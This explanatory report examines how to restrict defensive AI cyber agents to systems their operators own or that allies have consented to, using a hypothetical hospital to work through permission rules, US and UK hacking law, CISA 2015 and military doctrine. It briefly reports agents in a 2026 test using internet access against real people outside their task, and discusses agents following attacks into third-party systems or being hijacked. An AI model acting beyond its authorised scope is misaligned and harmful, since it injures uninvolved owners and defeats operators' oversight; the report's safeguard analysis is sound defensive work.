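# Limiting defensive AI cyber agents to owned or allied infrastructure

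## What it means to limit a defensive AI agent to certain systems

An AI agent is a language model that plans and carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a command line or firewall controls. Organisations have begun to use agents for defensive cyber operations, which are meant to protect a computer system by monitoring it, testing it for weaknesses, repairing it, isolating part of it, or deceiving or disrupting an attacker. An agent that does this work well can often break into other people's systems too, because both tasks require many of the same skills. One proposed safeguard does not reduce the agent's skills but allows it to act only on systems that its operator owns or whose owners have consented, and only with kinds of operation that the operator has listed beforehand.

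An imaginary hospital group runs its own data centre, rents an account from a cloud provider, and keeps its patient records in a service that a software vendor hosts. Its partner laboratory is a separate company with a direct connection to the hospital's network, so that test results come back quickly. Doctors and nurses read their work email on their phones. One night an attacker starts trying stolen passwords on the hospital's systems from a hijacked web server. The server belongs to a small, unrelated firm that doesn't know about the hijacking.

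### What the agent does

Most of the tools for responding to such an attack are older than language models. Some software collects logs across the network and raises alerts, and other software runs scripted responses, such as blocking an address. Boboila, Cadet and colleagues (2026) point out in *BlueSTAR* that human analysts still decide which alerts are real and which response suits them. That worked while attackers moved at human speed. According to figures they cite, the average intruder now takes 29 minutes to get from the first machine to a second, and the fastest on record took 27 seconds.

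In BlueSTAR, their experimental system, an agent makes that decision. Detectors first reduce the logs to a short list of suspicious signs, each tied to a particular machine or account. The agent needs this step. When the researchers tried language models on raw logs, even the best one was 3.7 times too slow, and precision (the share of alarms that are real) dropped to 3.8%. Fixed rules then respond immediately to attacks that match a known pattern. The language model acts after the rules, using a memory of earlier rounds, and picks from a fixed set of responses: end a session, revoke a credential, or cut a machine off from the network.

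In one test, the attacker kept returning with a stolen credential. The fixed rules alone repeatedly ended the attacker's session, while the full system went on to contain the credential itself. People still have to handle some steps, such as resetting the main administrator's password. So many services and scheduled tasks use that password that an automatic reset is unsafe during an attack, and the agent can only restrict the account and call for help. The tests ran on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for training or testing, so the results don't show how the system would perform in a working hospital.

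*A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) found that the vast majority of defensive agents kept a human in the loop. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026) still describes fully agentic defence as largely conceptual or at an early stage. It reserves the term for systems that choose among several responses and act without anyone's approval at the time, although people approve the design and its limits in advance. If defence does become fully agentic, human judgement would enter mainly through the agent's scope, which is the set of targets and operations that its operator permits. The agent would repeat any mistake in that scope at machine speed.

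### Why attacker and defender need the same skill

Ending a session or isolating a machine requires administrator privileges, not hacking skill, but those privileges are still dangerous. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) notes that an agent that can quarantine machines and revoke credentials carries a different risk from one that only makes recommendations. An agent with those powers could mistakenly lock a hospital ward out of its own records.

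Defensive and offensive work overlap mainly in testing. Suppose the hospital wants to know whether a server in its data centre has a security flaw. The agent probes the server, guesses at a flaw, and writes an exploit, a piece of code that uses the flaw, to confirm the guess. An attacker would take the same steps in the same order and would differ from the defender only afterwards, by breaking in instead of writing a repair.

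Defensive and offensive abilities already overlapped in 2016, when DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a contest between automated systems. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026) recounts how each system patched flaws in its own software and exploited the flaws it found in its rivals'. The way developers measure danger also reflects this overlap. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches the company's "Critical" level if, for instance, it can find unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems and build working exploits for them without human help. That definition applies no matter whose systems they are, and OpenAI argues in the same post that such models should help defenders find flaws first.

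The same skills don't necessarily benefit attackers and defenders equally. Dotterrer and colleagues observe that a lone attacker can run offensive automation with very little infrastructure, whereas a defender has to fit the agent into existing systems, validate it and get several departments to agree.

AI models can now attack computer systems with considerable skill. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published results from a cyber range with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was fighting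 back, and a configuration error gave the models a better start than AISI had intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre therefore warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, though it thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could get into some share of British company networks on their own. Results on real software and hardware are more mixed. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation by the security firm Irregular, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges and none of the hardest grade.

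### The permission as a rule

The safeguard comes down to a single rule. The agent may take an action only if the permission lists that kind of action for that class of target, authority over the target is valid at the moment the action takes effect, and any further condition holds, such as human approval, a time window or a cap on the rate. For an action *a* on a target *x* at time *t*:

allowed(*a*, *x*, *t*) = L(kind of *a*, class of *x*) ∧ V(*a*, *x*, *t*) ∧ F(*a*, *x*, *t*)

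L is true if the list has an entry for that pair. V is true if someone entitled to authorise the action on that system has done so and the authorisation is still valid. F is true if the further conditions hold. The symbol ∧ means "and", so an action is out of scope if any of the three is false, which includes any action missing from the list.

Each permission on the list pairs an action with a class of machines. The hospital might let the agent isolate office workstations in its data centre, but only read the logs that the laboratory shares from its machines. The small firm's web server is not on the list, so the agent may not enter it, even if doing so would be easy. The agent may still drop the firm's traffic at the hospital's firewall, because the hospital owns the firewall.

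Being able to reach a system does not give an agent authority to act on it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), which deals with keeping AI systems under human control, gives the example of an AI system that has the access it needs to read a social media site but lacks permission to post there. Similarly, the hospital's agent can reach the laboratory's machines over the direct connection, but that connection exists for test results and does not by itself authorize the agent to act on those machines. Who can grant authority over a rented or hosted system is partly a legal question.

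The words "at the moment the action takes effect" are needed because agents queue their work. Suppose a laboratory has agreed to a test of one of its servers. At 2:00 the agent schedules the test for 2:10, and at 2:05 the laboratory withdraws its consent. If the agent's authority were checked only at 2:00, the test would still run. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, addresses this with a version number that goes up whenever the agent's authority changes. Each approved action carries the version number that was current when it was approved, and a checkpoint next to the protected system rejects any action whose number is out of date. Shajari tested the design only on a simulated trading system, which shows that it can work in software but not how well it would work across a hospital network.

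Under Shajari's framework, one permission is at least as tight as another only if the second allows every action that the first allows. A hospital that removes credential revocation from an agent's permitted actions but adds the laboratory's servers has not tightened the permission, because the new one allows actions that the old one did not. Somebody has to judge whether the trade is a good one.

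Further conditions cover the combined effects of actions, which a check on single actions would miss. Isolating one infected workstation inconveniences one nurse, but isolating four hundred could close the hospital, even though each isolation would pass the check on its own. In *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for deciding what an organisation's agents may do, the decision therefore covers simultaneous actions, their order and their total exposure. One of its levels of independence requires explicit human approval for every consequential action on the outside world.

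Something also has to enforce the rule, and the language model is a poor choice because it is what the rule restricts. *PocketAgents* (2026) describes a cleaner arrangement in which agents investigate and write structured reports, a data file defines what the agents may request in those reports, and deterministic software checks each request before anything changes on the network.

A perfect check would keep the agent off the small firm's web server, but the agent could still misjudge what to do on the hospital's own systems. An attacker might plant misleading evidence so that the agent isolates a healthy server in the hospital's data centre. Isolating a server is a listed action and the hospital has authority over the server, yet the outcome is what the attacker wanted. *Accountable partial understanding* makes the general point that an action taken under delegated authority can be formally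 authorised and still go against what the organisation meant.

### How the rule differs from refusals and bans

AI companies already restrict cyber work by training their models to refuse certain requests. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests that try to trick a model into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports applying a stricter boundary to accounts it assesses as higher risk. A refusal policy like this depends on the request and on who seems to be making it. But a hospital technician and an intruder can use the same words to ask for a server to be checked for known holes, and nobody can tell from those words whose server it is. The permission rule can allow the check on the hospital's server and forbid it on the small firm's, even if the requests are identical.

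The rule binds only agents whose operators have adopted it, so it does not restrain an intruder running his own agent. A refusal by the model may still help against him, although by OpenAI's figures the model failed to refuse about one in twelve tricky requests.

A ban would go further and forbid any agent capable of breaking into systems. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* considers a blanket ban on the most autonomous of these agents, which could run a whole campaign at the level of top criminal groups or state hackers. It argues that such a ban is unlikely to succeed because states want these agents too much and earlier attempts at arms control in cyberspace made little progress. It also cites a March 2026 strategy in which the United States promises to adopt agentic AI for network defence and disruption.

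That argument concerns whether a ban is feasible, so someone could accept it and still want one. A plainer objection is that a ban would take away the hospital's means of finding security holes while criminals kept theirs. Free tools that carry out break-in tests on their own are already in circulation, according to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*. Limiting the agent's scope is an attempt to allow testing while preventing the agent from entering systems without permission.

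### Four ways the rule can fail

On the night of the attack, the rule could let the hospital down in any of these ways:

- The agent misidentifies a target: the hospital gave up a cloud address last week, the provider has passed it to another customer, and the agent, working from an old inventory, tests a stranger's machine for holes.
- Nothing enforces the rule: it exists only as a line in the agent's instructions, the network lets the agent connect anywhere, and the agent follows the attack back into the small firm's web server, a hazard that is not far-fetched given that agents in an AISI test in 2026 used their internet access against real people outside their task, as AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) recounts.
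- The effects travel: the agent isolates a database server in the hospital's own data centre, with every right to do so, and the partner laboratory loses the orders for the blood samples it was about to test.
- The holder of the permission is hostile: an intruder takes over an administrator's account, adds the patient-records service to the list of systems to test, and has the hospital's own agent break in for him.

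## What makes a system owned, allied or authorised

A hospital listing the systems its agent may act on could start with those it owns, but "owned" can mean four things. Legal title is ownership in the everyday sense, including the right to sell the machine. Technical control is the ability to change how the machine runs, usually through an administrator's password. Responsibility for the data is the duty to protect the information on the machine, which for patient records comes mostly from privacy law and contracts. Authority to consent is the right to let somebody else do a particular thing to the machine. Only authority to consent makes an operation authorised. The other three are evidence, sometimes weak, of who has that authority.

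The hospital has all four over an office workstation in its own data centre, so the distinction makes no difference there. It matters for the rented cloud account, the hosted patient records, the leased radiology scanner, and the phones on which staff read work email.

### Who can give permission on the hospital's systems

When a hospital rents cloud servers, the provider owns the physical computers and controls the software that divides them among customers. The hospital controls only its virtual machines, simulated computers that run side by side on shared hardware. It can freely scan them or shut them down, but the provider's terms limit how it may attack them in tests. Amazon Web Services, for example, lets customers run break-in tests on a published list of services without asking first, but forbids attacks that flood a system with traffic.

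The hospital is responsible to its patients for the hosted records but has little control over the system that holds them, because the vendor runs the software, often for many hospitals on one installation. A test that exposed a flaw could also open the other hospitals' records, so the hospital should not approve such a test alone.

A leasing company may own a hospital's scanner while the manufacturer holds the service password and maintains the software. The hospital has the scanner in its building and can unplug it from the network, but should first check that no patient is in it. A nurse's phone belongs to the nurse. If she has let the hospital install a work profile, a separate area for work apps, the hospital can inspect or erase only that area.

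Under ordinary contracts, permission for the three operations would come from these parties:

| System | Scan | Exploit test | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud account | Hospital, for its own virtual machines | Hospital, within the provider's testing rules | Hospital, for its own virtual machines |
| Hosted records | Vendor | Vendor | Vendor; the hospital can only close its own staff's accounts |
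| Leased scanner | Hospital, within the maintenance terms | Hospital and manufacturer, and the leasing company if the lease requires it | Hospital, once clinical staff agree |
| Staff phones | Nurse; hospital for the work profile | Nurse | Nurse; hospital for the work profile |

A contract can change any of these entries, so an agent's permission has to be based on the contracts, not the equipment register. Verifying that a given address is one of these systems is a separate, technical problem.

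### Authorisation in US and UK hacking law

The main US law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybercrime and the Law* (2023) lists seven kinds of conduct that it prohibits, including taking information through unauthorised access and damaging a computer by sending it code or a command. The offence of taking information applies to anyone who obtains information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or in a way that "exceeds authorized access". The offence covers at least every computer that connects to the internet. The maximum sentence is ten years, and victims who suffer damage or loss can also sue.

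The Supreme Court settled part of what "exceeds authorized access" means in *Van Buren v. United States*. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, ran a licence plate through a police database for about $5,000 in an FBI sting. His login let him look up any plate, but his department allowed searches only for police work. Barrett (2021) wrote for the majority that he had not violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Her "gates-up-or-down" test asks whether a person can enter a system, and whether they can enter a particular area inside it. Under this test, someone commits the offence by using a valid login to get into a folder that is closed to them, but not by opening a folder they may access for a bad reason.

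The Court left open whether a gate has to be a technical barrier, as the ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law* discusses. Suppose the partner laboratory gives the hospital's agent an account that can open every folder on a server, but the hospital agrees in writing that the agent will read only the folder of test results. If the agent reads the other folders, the hospital has broken the agreement, but it's unclear whether anyone has broken the Act. A laboratory that wants its limit to be enforceable under criminal law would do better to lock the other folders.

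Permission to look at a system also doesn't include permission to shut it down. The Act defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information, and a shutdown impairs availability. An agent with a valid login to the laboratory's server would need separate authority to shut the server down.

Sometimes two parties both claim the right to consent. Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity, can log in to people's Amazon accounts with passwords they supply and shop for them. Amazon sued, alleging that Comet kept entering the accounts after Amazon expressly revoked its permission. According to Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), the court granted a preliminary injunction because Amazon was likely to show that the access could be unauthorised even though the customers had agreed to it. The injunction was on hold pending an appeal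 as of July 2026, so it would be rash to rely heavily on it. If the reasoning survives the appeal, the hospital is in a similar position to an Amazon customer. It can give its agent a password to the records service, but the vendor can still refuse the agent access.

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 comes closer to making authority to consent the explicit test. Under section 17, access is unauthorised if the person is not entitled to control access "of the kind in question" and has no consent from anyone who is. The test does not refer to ownership, and consent to one kind of access does not cover another. For acts that might impair a computer, such as a shutdown, consent must come from someone who has responsibility for the computer and is entitled to decide whether the act may be done.

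British courts have also dealt with a version of the question that *Van Buren* left open. In *ex parte Allison*, decided in 1999, an American Express employee could open any customer's account on her computer but was authorised to open only those assigned to her. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that her access to the other accounts was unauthorised. An agent that goes outside a written scope might therefore put its operator in more legal danger in London than in New York, even if no technical barrier stopped it in either place.

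Both laws depend on a person's state of mind, which makes them harder to apply when software chose the target. The British offence requires the person to know that the access is unauthorised. Alston & Bird found no US criminal case about hacking by an AI agent acting on its own, and they expect prosecutors to struggle if a security agent leaves its permitted environment in a way nobody could have anticipated. Prosecution is easier if the operator ignored earlier warnings, disabled safeguards or knowingly gave the agent excessive permissions. A vague instruction to a highly capable agent falls between these cases, because a court might ask how foreseeable the break-in was. Civil claims are harder to escape, and California now generally bars defendants from avoiding liability solely on the ground that an AI system acted autonomously.

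### The US Act that permits defensive measures

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is the closest match in US law to the safeguard. Its main permission appears in the U.S. Code under *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*. A private organisation may operate a "defensive measure" on its own systems to protect its own rights or property. It may also operate one on another organisation's system if that organisation consents in writing to the measure. For a federal system, an authorised representative of the agency must give the written consent. A similar rule for monitoring also requires written consent for anyone else's system.

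Under the Act, a measure that runs on someone else's system must be meant to protect the rights or property of whoever consented. Suppose the laboratory signs an agreement that lets the hospital's agent isolate infected laboratory machines. The Act's wording covers isolations that protect the laboratory, but not those that protect only the hospital, even though the laboratory has consented. The second kind could still be lawful, because the Act doesn't restrict otherwise lawful activity and the laboratory's consent would count as authorisation under the hacking law.

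The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024) define a defensive measure as one that detects, prevents or mitigates a known or suspected threat or vulnerability. They exclude any measure that destroys a system, makes it unusable, gives unauthorised access to it or substantially harms it, unless the system belongs to the organisation operating the measure or to an entity that "is authorized to provide consent and has provided consent". Another owner's consent therefore counts only if that owner has the authority to give it.

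This exclusion depends on a measure's effects, regardless of its target. If the hospital's agent isolates the hospital's own database server and this makes the laboratory's ordering system unusable, the isolation may fall outside the definition. The word "substantially" leaves room for minor harm to outsiders, but the text gives no numerical threshold. A measure outside the definition isn't automatically a crime, but this Act doesn't permit it, so it needs another legal basis.

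The wording is odd when applied to the leased scanner, because the permission covers systems "of" the organisation while the exclusion concerns systems "not owned by" it. On a literal reading, the hospital might treat the scanner as its own for measures that only detect an attack, but need the leasing company's consent for a measure that could make it unusable.

The Act also lets organisations share signs of an attack with one another. A neighbouring hospital could send the address of the small firm's hijacked web server, and the agent could block it at the firewall. A defensive measure can start on the defender's own systems and end up on somebody else's. Raghavan, Engelking and Tang (2026), in *Cyber Offense*, give the example of a canary token, which is hidden in a file and reports when somebody opens the file. The token is legal on the organisation's own network, but it could violate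 the hacking law if a thief copies the file and the token keeps reporting from the thief's machine.

The Act is in force through 11 December 2026, and its future after that is uncertain. Congress first set it to expire on 30 September 2025. It lapsed during that autumn's government shutdown and again early in 2026, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). The extension that President Trump signed on 3 February 2026 was retroactive to the original expiry, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, so organisations that relied on the Act during a lapse learned only afterwards that they were covered. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* reports that this extension changed only the expiry date.

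A stopgap funding law passed in September set the current deadline. IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline* reports that lawmakers were still discussing another stopgap at the start of December. A longer renewal has support in both parties, but Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the relevant Senate committee, has held it up over free speech concerns. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* describes a defence bill, passed by the House, that would extend the Act through 2035 and address AI used strictly for cybersecurity.

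If this Act lapsed, the hospital could still defend its own machines, because its authority over them doesn't come from the Act. But it would lose protections for sharing threat information and a permission to monitor that applies "notwithstanding any other provision of law". That phrase is most useful where monitoring picks up other people's messages and wiretap law might otherwise apply.

### Friendly, neutral and adversary cyberspace

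Armed forces sort systems differently because they may have orders to act on an enemy's systems. The 2018 edition of *Joint Publication 3-12*, the US military's doctrine on cyberspace operations, uses three colours. Blue cyberspace is what the United States and its mission partners protect, plus other areas that the Defense Department may be ordered to protect. Red cyberspace is what an adversary owns or controls, and gray cyberspace is everything else.

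The blue label therefore identifies whom the military defends and doesn't establish that the owner has consented to anything. A power company's network could be blue because the military has orders to protect it, even if the company has never agreed to let a military agent run on its machines. For a system to be red, the doctrine requires control to the exclusion of others, so an intruder's hidden presence isn't enough. The small firm's web server would still be gray if the firm was running its website on it as usual, so an agent would be wrong to label every machine an attack came from as red.

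The doctrine also divides defensive operations into internal defensive measures, which take place inside the network that the force is defending, and response actions, which take place outside it without the permission of the affected system's owner. Response actions need a properly coordinated military order. The safeguard in this report would permit the internal measures and rule out the response actions.

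In a "hunt forward" mission, US Cyber Command, which runs the military's cyber operations, sends a team to look for intruders on a partner country's networks at that country's invitation. These missions fit neither of the descriptions above neatly, because the team works abroad but with the owner's permission. A three-month mission to Lithuania in 2022 covered defence and foreign ministry networks, and Lithuanian specialists worked alongside the Americans. This is the military arrangement closest to the "allied" half of the safeguard, because the host chooses the networks and the purpose is to find intruders there, not to follow them back to their own networks.

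A NATO research group, IST-152, proposed a tighter limit for software in a 2018 reference architecture for autonomous agents that would run on friendly military computers and fight enemy malware there. The agents would sense what was happening, plan, act, learn and negotiate with other agents, often with no working link to a human commander. The designers accepted that an agent might have to do damage, such as deleting infected software that a vehicle depended on. They would allow destructive action only on the computer where the agent resided, and only under rules of engagement. An agent therefore couldn't wipe the friendly computer next to it, even if the same army owned both. The design was a proposal, so it isn't evidence of how well such a limit works in battle.

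### What an ally can consent to

Calling a system allied leaves out most of the decisions about what a defensive agent may do to it. A laboratory may be a hospital's partner, but its machines are allied infrastructure only for the operations the laboratory has agreed to. It might let the hospital's agent scan them at any hour, test exploits on Sundays, and shut them down only after a telephone call.

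Consent must also come from someone with the authority to give it. The 2015 Act requires written consent from the "entity" but doesn't specify which employee can sign. A night technician may have the password to every server in the laboratory but no right to bind the company. Intruders move between machines in under half an hour, and finding a director that quickly at three in the morning isn't realistic, so the parties need to settle consent for urgent operations beforehand. The agreement should name the people who can extend it, because an attacker might pose as someone with that authority.

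In arrangements between states, the government usually signs the agreement. Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a state's valid consent prevents another state's act from being a wrong against it, as long as the act stays within the limits of that consent. This consent may be enough for a hunt forward team to work on a ministry's network, but on a private telephone company's network the team may also need the company's permission under national law. A government might have legal powers to order access, but a company compelled to give it wouldn't be an ally in the sense used here.

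Consent can end on a set date, when the ally withdraws it, or when the facts it was based on change. If an allied laboratory sells a server or moves its records to another host, its earlier consent no longer covers the system the agent will find. Withdrawal is harder to handle during an operation, because checking consent just before each action can stop a queued test but can't reconnect a server the agent has already isolated. The agreement needs to state who will restore the server and how quickly, since the hospital running the agent may no longer have authority to work on it.

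The laboratory's consent does not automatically cover its suppliers and customers. Suppose it rents its results server from a hosting firm and sends results from it to thirty clinics. It can't authorise a test of the hosting firm's equipment or a scan of the clinics' computers, because nobody can pass on a permission they don't have. If H is the set of operations on the server that the hosting firm lets the laboratory authorise, L is the set that the laboratory permits the hospital, and A is the set that the hospital permits its agent, then the agent may perform only what lies in all of them:

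permitted = H ∩ L ∩ A

The symbol ∩ means the overlap between sets. Suppose the hosting firm allows scans, exploit tests and isolation, the laboratory allows scans and isolation, and the hospital allows its agent scans and exploit tests. The agent may then only run scans, because all three parties allow nothing else. Each further link can only shrink the set of permitted actions, so a long chain of partners tends to leave an agent with very little it may do. The hospital could get more permissions by asking each party directly, but it would have many more agreements to keep current.

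A chain of permission can also break without the hospital knowing. If the hosting firm tightens its testing rules, the laboratory's signed consent stays the same. Unless their agreement requires the laboratory to tell the hospital about the change, the hospital's agent may keep working from an outdated permission.

### Does consent make an operation harmless to others?

Limiting an agent to consenting systems is attractive largely because it seems to protect everybody else. Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

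1. Whoever consents has authority over the system that the agent acts on.
2. The consent covers this operation, and the person giving it understood what it might do.
3. Everyone whom the operation affects has either consented or is someone the consenting party can speak for.
4. So the operation harms nobody without their agreement.

The owner of a leased scanner or hosted records may lack the authority to approve an agent's work on them, because title, control and authority sit with different parties. Consent can also fail when a director signs a form that permits "testing", expecting a scan, and the agent runs live exploits. Better paperwork could fix much of this.

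A better agreement between the hospital and the laboratory won't fix the third premise, because the people affected may not be party to it. Raghavan and colleagues warn that an operation against one virtual machine in the cloud may affect the underlying physical hardware, which unwitting third parties share. They are writing about attackers' machines, but a consenting hospital's virtual machine shares hardware in the same way. A test that overloads the hospital's rented share could slow the service of a neighbouring customer who never agreed to the test.

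Cloud providers work hard to keep their customers apart, so many operations are unlikely to affect anyone else. Reading a log or ending one stolen login session, for example, will rarely disturb another customer. This separation offers less protection against floods of traffic, exploits that crash the underlying software, and shutdowns of anything that other organisations rely on. These are also the operations for which people most want the reassurance of consent.

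Customers who sign a cloud contract accept some risk from other tenants on the shared hardware, such as slow afternoons when those tenants are busy, but it's hard to read that as agreement to another tenant's exploit tests. The argument that customers accepted the risk also doesn't cover people who signed nothing, such as a patient at one of the thirty clinics whose blood result doesn't arrive.

The third premise is therefore an empirical claim about each operation, and the owner's signature is no evidence for it. Consent can settle whether the owner has a complaint, but whether anyone else will have one depends on what is connected to the system, which the owner may not fully know. The 2015 Act treats these questions separately. Written consent allows a measure to be used on another organisation's system, but the exclusion for substantial harm still applies to everybody who hasn't consented.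 The hospital's permission rule would also need a separate condition on likely effects, which the agent must meet even when the laboratory has signed.

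## Which operations count as defensive

The hospital's permission lists kinds of operation as well as systems, so somebody has to decide which kinds to include. Limiting the list to defensive operations still requires a test for what counts as defensive. People may judge an operation by the operator's purpose, the technique, or the effect, but each test misclassifies some ordinary cases.

### Purpose, technique and effect

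If purpose is the test, an operation is defensive whenever the person behind it means to protect something. The hospital's agent would then be acting defensively if it broke into the small firm's hijacked web server to delete the attacker's tools, even though the firm did nothing wrong. Governments have even more room to stretch the word. The UK National Cyber Force's *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice* describes cyber operations that reach adversaries anywhere in the world as part of the response to serious threats, and most of those would count as defensive on purpose alone. According to *UK Active Cyber Defence* (2019), the British meaning of "active cyber defence" excludes hacking back, while other countries use the phrase for more offensive operations.

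Classifying operations by technique would make writing an exploit an attack and installing a patch defence. That would rule out break-in tests on the hospital's own servers, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) considers a defensive use of offensive techniques, according to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*. It would also rule out adversary simulation, in which testers imitate a real attacker to see whether the defenders notice. Some of these exercises start inside the customer's network, as if the first break-in had already succeeded, according to ITPro's *NCSC issues advice on cyber adversary simulation*.

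A technique that looks defensive can also serve an attacker. Some intruders patch the flaw they came in by so that rival criminals can't follow them, and their patch may be identical to the one an administrator would install. Attackers and defenders also use some of the same tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* describes how attackers adopted ARTEX and similar agent frameworks, which began as legitimate penetration-testing tools. One security firm has found such frameworks running on 8,105 machines.

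Judging an operation by its effect comes closest to what people care about, but an agent has to choose before it knows the effect. This test can also give perverse results. A stranger who breaks into the hospital's server, fixes a flaw and leaves would count as a defender because the hospital is safer, while a careful administrator whose patch unexpectedly crashes the pharmacy system would count as an attacker.

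The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 combines the tests of purpose and effect, because a defensive measure must address a threat and must not substantially harm outsiders. The hospital can go further and apply each test where it works best. Managers can consider purpose when they grant the permission, and software can check the technique and target before each action. The permission can also include conditions on likely effects.

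### From reading logs to entering someone else's system

The table lists operations roughly from least to most intrusive. The entries are estimates for a hospital, except for the patching deadline, which comes from *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI* (Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues, 2026).

| Operation | Can the hospital undo it? | Who bears a mistake | How fast it must happen |
|---|---|---|---|
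| Reading logs | Nothing to undo, but a leak of private data is permanent | Patients and staff named in the logs | Continuously |
| Setting decoys | Yes, by deleting them | Staff who stumble on them | Days ahead |
| Blocking traffic | Yes, in seconds, once somebody notices | Legitimate users of the blocked address | Seconds to minutes |
| Isolating a machine | Yes, but not the work missed meanwhile | Everyone who relies on the machine | Seconds to minutes |
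| Revoking credentials | Yes, by issuing new ones | The account's holder, and any program that logs in with it | Seconds to minutes |
| Patching | Sometimes, by restoring the old version | Users and connected partners | Days, sometimes hours |
| Exploiting its own system as a test | Usually, but damaged data needs a backup | Users, and neighbours on shared hardware | No hurry |
| Redirecting an attacker's traffic | Yes, by deleting the rule | Legitimate users sent to the wrong place | Seconds to minutes |
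| Entering another's system | No | The system's owner | Rarely urgent if a block at the firewall holds |

A decoy might be a fake administrator password in a file that staff have no reason to open, so anyone who tries it is probably an intruder. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the NCSC recommended decoys against attacking agents in November 2026, partly because they use up an agent's time and its limited number of attempts. Redirection also uses a decoy. The defensive agent changes the routing on the hospital's network so that the attacker's session reaches a fake server. This all happens on hospital equipment, whereas sending the traffic back to its source would hit the small firm.

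The usual argument for letting an agent act alone is speed, and it's a good argument for some operations. Intruders sometimes move to a second machine in under a minute, so a block that needs a manager's approval may come too late. Power grids need even faster responses. Yazdinejad and colleagues give the example of a compromised substation that a defensive system may have to isolate within milliseconds to stop failures from cascading.

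Fast attacks are older than AI agents. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) cites WannaCry, ransomware that spread between networks by itself in 2017 and reached an estimated 3 to 16 million computers. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw about two months earlier, so organisations that installed it at an ordinary human pace had already fixed it. The case for autonomy is therefore strongest for blocking, isolating and revoking, and much weaker for patching, because a person usually has hours to approve a patch. Speed is hardly a reason to run exploit tests autonomously.

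### Direct target and downstream effect

The direct target of an action is the system the agent aims it at. A downstream effect is any effect the action then has on other systems.

Suppose the hospital has a server that receives blood results from the partner laboratory. The agent installs a patch that switches off an old encryption method with a known weakness. Every check at the hospital passes, but the laboratory's ten-year-old software supports only the old method, so it can no longer connect. Results pile up at the laboratory until a doctor rings to ask where they are.

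The direct target was the hospital's own server, which the hospital was entitled to patch. The damage appeared on the laboratory's machine, which the agent had no permission to change. Checking the target would not have prevented this, because the agent never touched that machine. The hospital would have needed a condition about the server's connections, such as a trial run of the patch with each partner that sends data to the server.

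### What the hospital's agent may do, and to whom

The next table applies the permission rule to the hospital. "Needs approval" means a named person must agree to the particular action. In the allied column, the laboratory must also have consented to that kind of operation. When the agent blocks or redirects traffic, its direct target is always the hospital's own network equipment, so in those two rows, the columns show whose traffic it stops or diverts.

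| Operation | Owned | Allied | Third-party | Attacker's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read logs | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Set decoys | Allowed | Needs approval | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Block traffic | Allowed | Needs approval | Allowed | Allowed |
| Isolate a machine | Allowed | Needs approval | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Revoke credentials | Allowed | Needs approval | Forbidden | Forbidden |
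| Patch | Needs approval | Needs approval | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Exploit as a test | Needs approval | Needs approval | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Redirect traffic | Needs approval | Needs approval | Needs approval | Allowed |
| Enter and search | Allowed | Needs approval | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Equipment that patients depend on is an exception to the owned column: there the agent needs approval for everything except reading logs.

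Several cells are open to dispute. The hospital owns the firewall and has no obligation to accept anyone's connections, but the small firm never agreed to have its traffic blocked, and its genuine emails to the hospital may stop arriving. The block should expire after, say, an hour, because the firm may have cleaned its server by then. The agent should ask for approval before blocking a whole range of addresses, since a range can contain thousands of unrelated organisations.

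Blocking the laboratory is harder because patients are waiting for blood results, even though the hospital has the same authority over its firewall as before and consent isn't an obstacle. But malware coming in over the direct connection could spread before anybody approves a block. A hospital could approve a narrow block in advance, limited to ten minutes and to one laboratory machine that doesn't send results.

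The objection to making the agent wait for a person to review each patch is that criminals may exploit a newly published flaw within hours. While it waits, the agent can block outside access to the flawed program, which is safer than installing an unreviewed patch. This doesn't work for a program that must stay open to the outside, so the hospital needs somebody on call who can approve patches at night.

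The hospital has a reason to let the agent test its servers freely, since attackers will test them anyway, but a failed exploit can crash a live system. NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI managing the increasing risks from vulnerabilities* advises that AI used to look for flaws should ideally have access only to a testing or development environment. The agent could attack a copy of the records server any number of times, provided the copy contains no real patient data, but would need permission before trying anything on a live machine.

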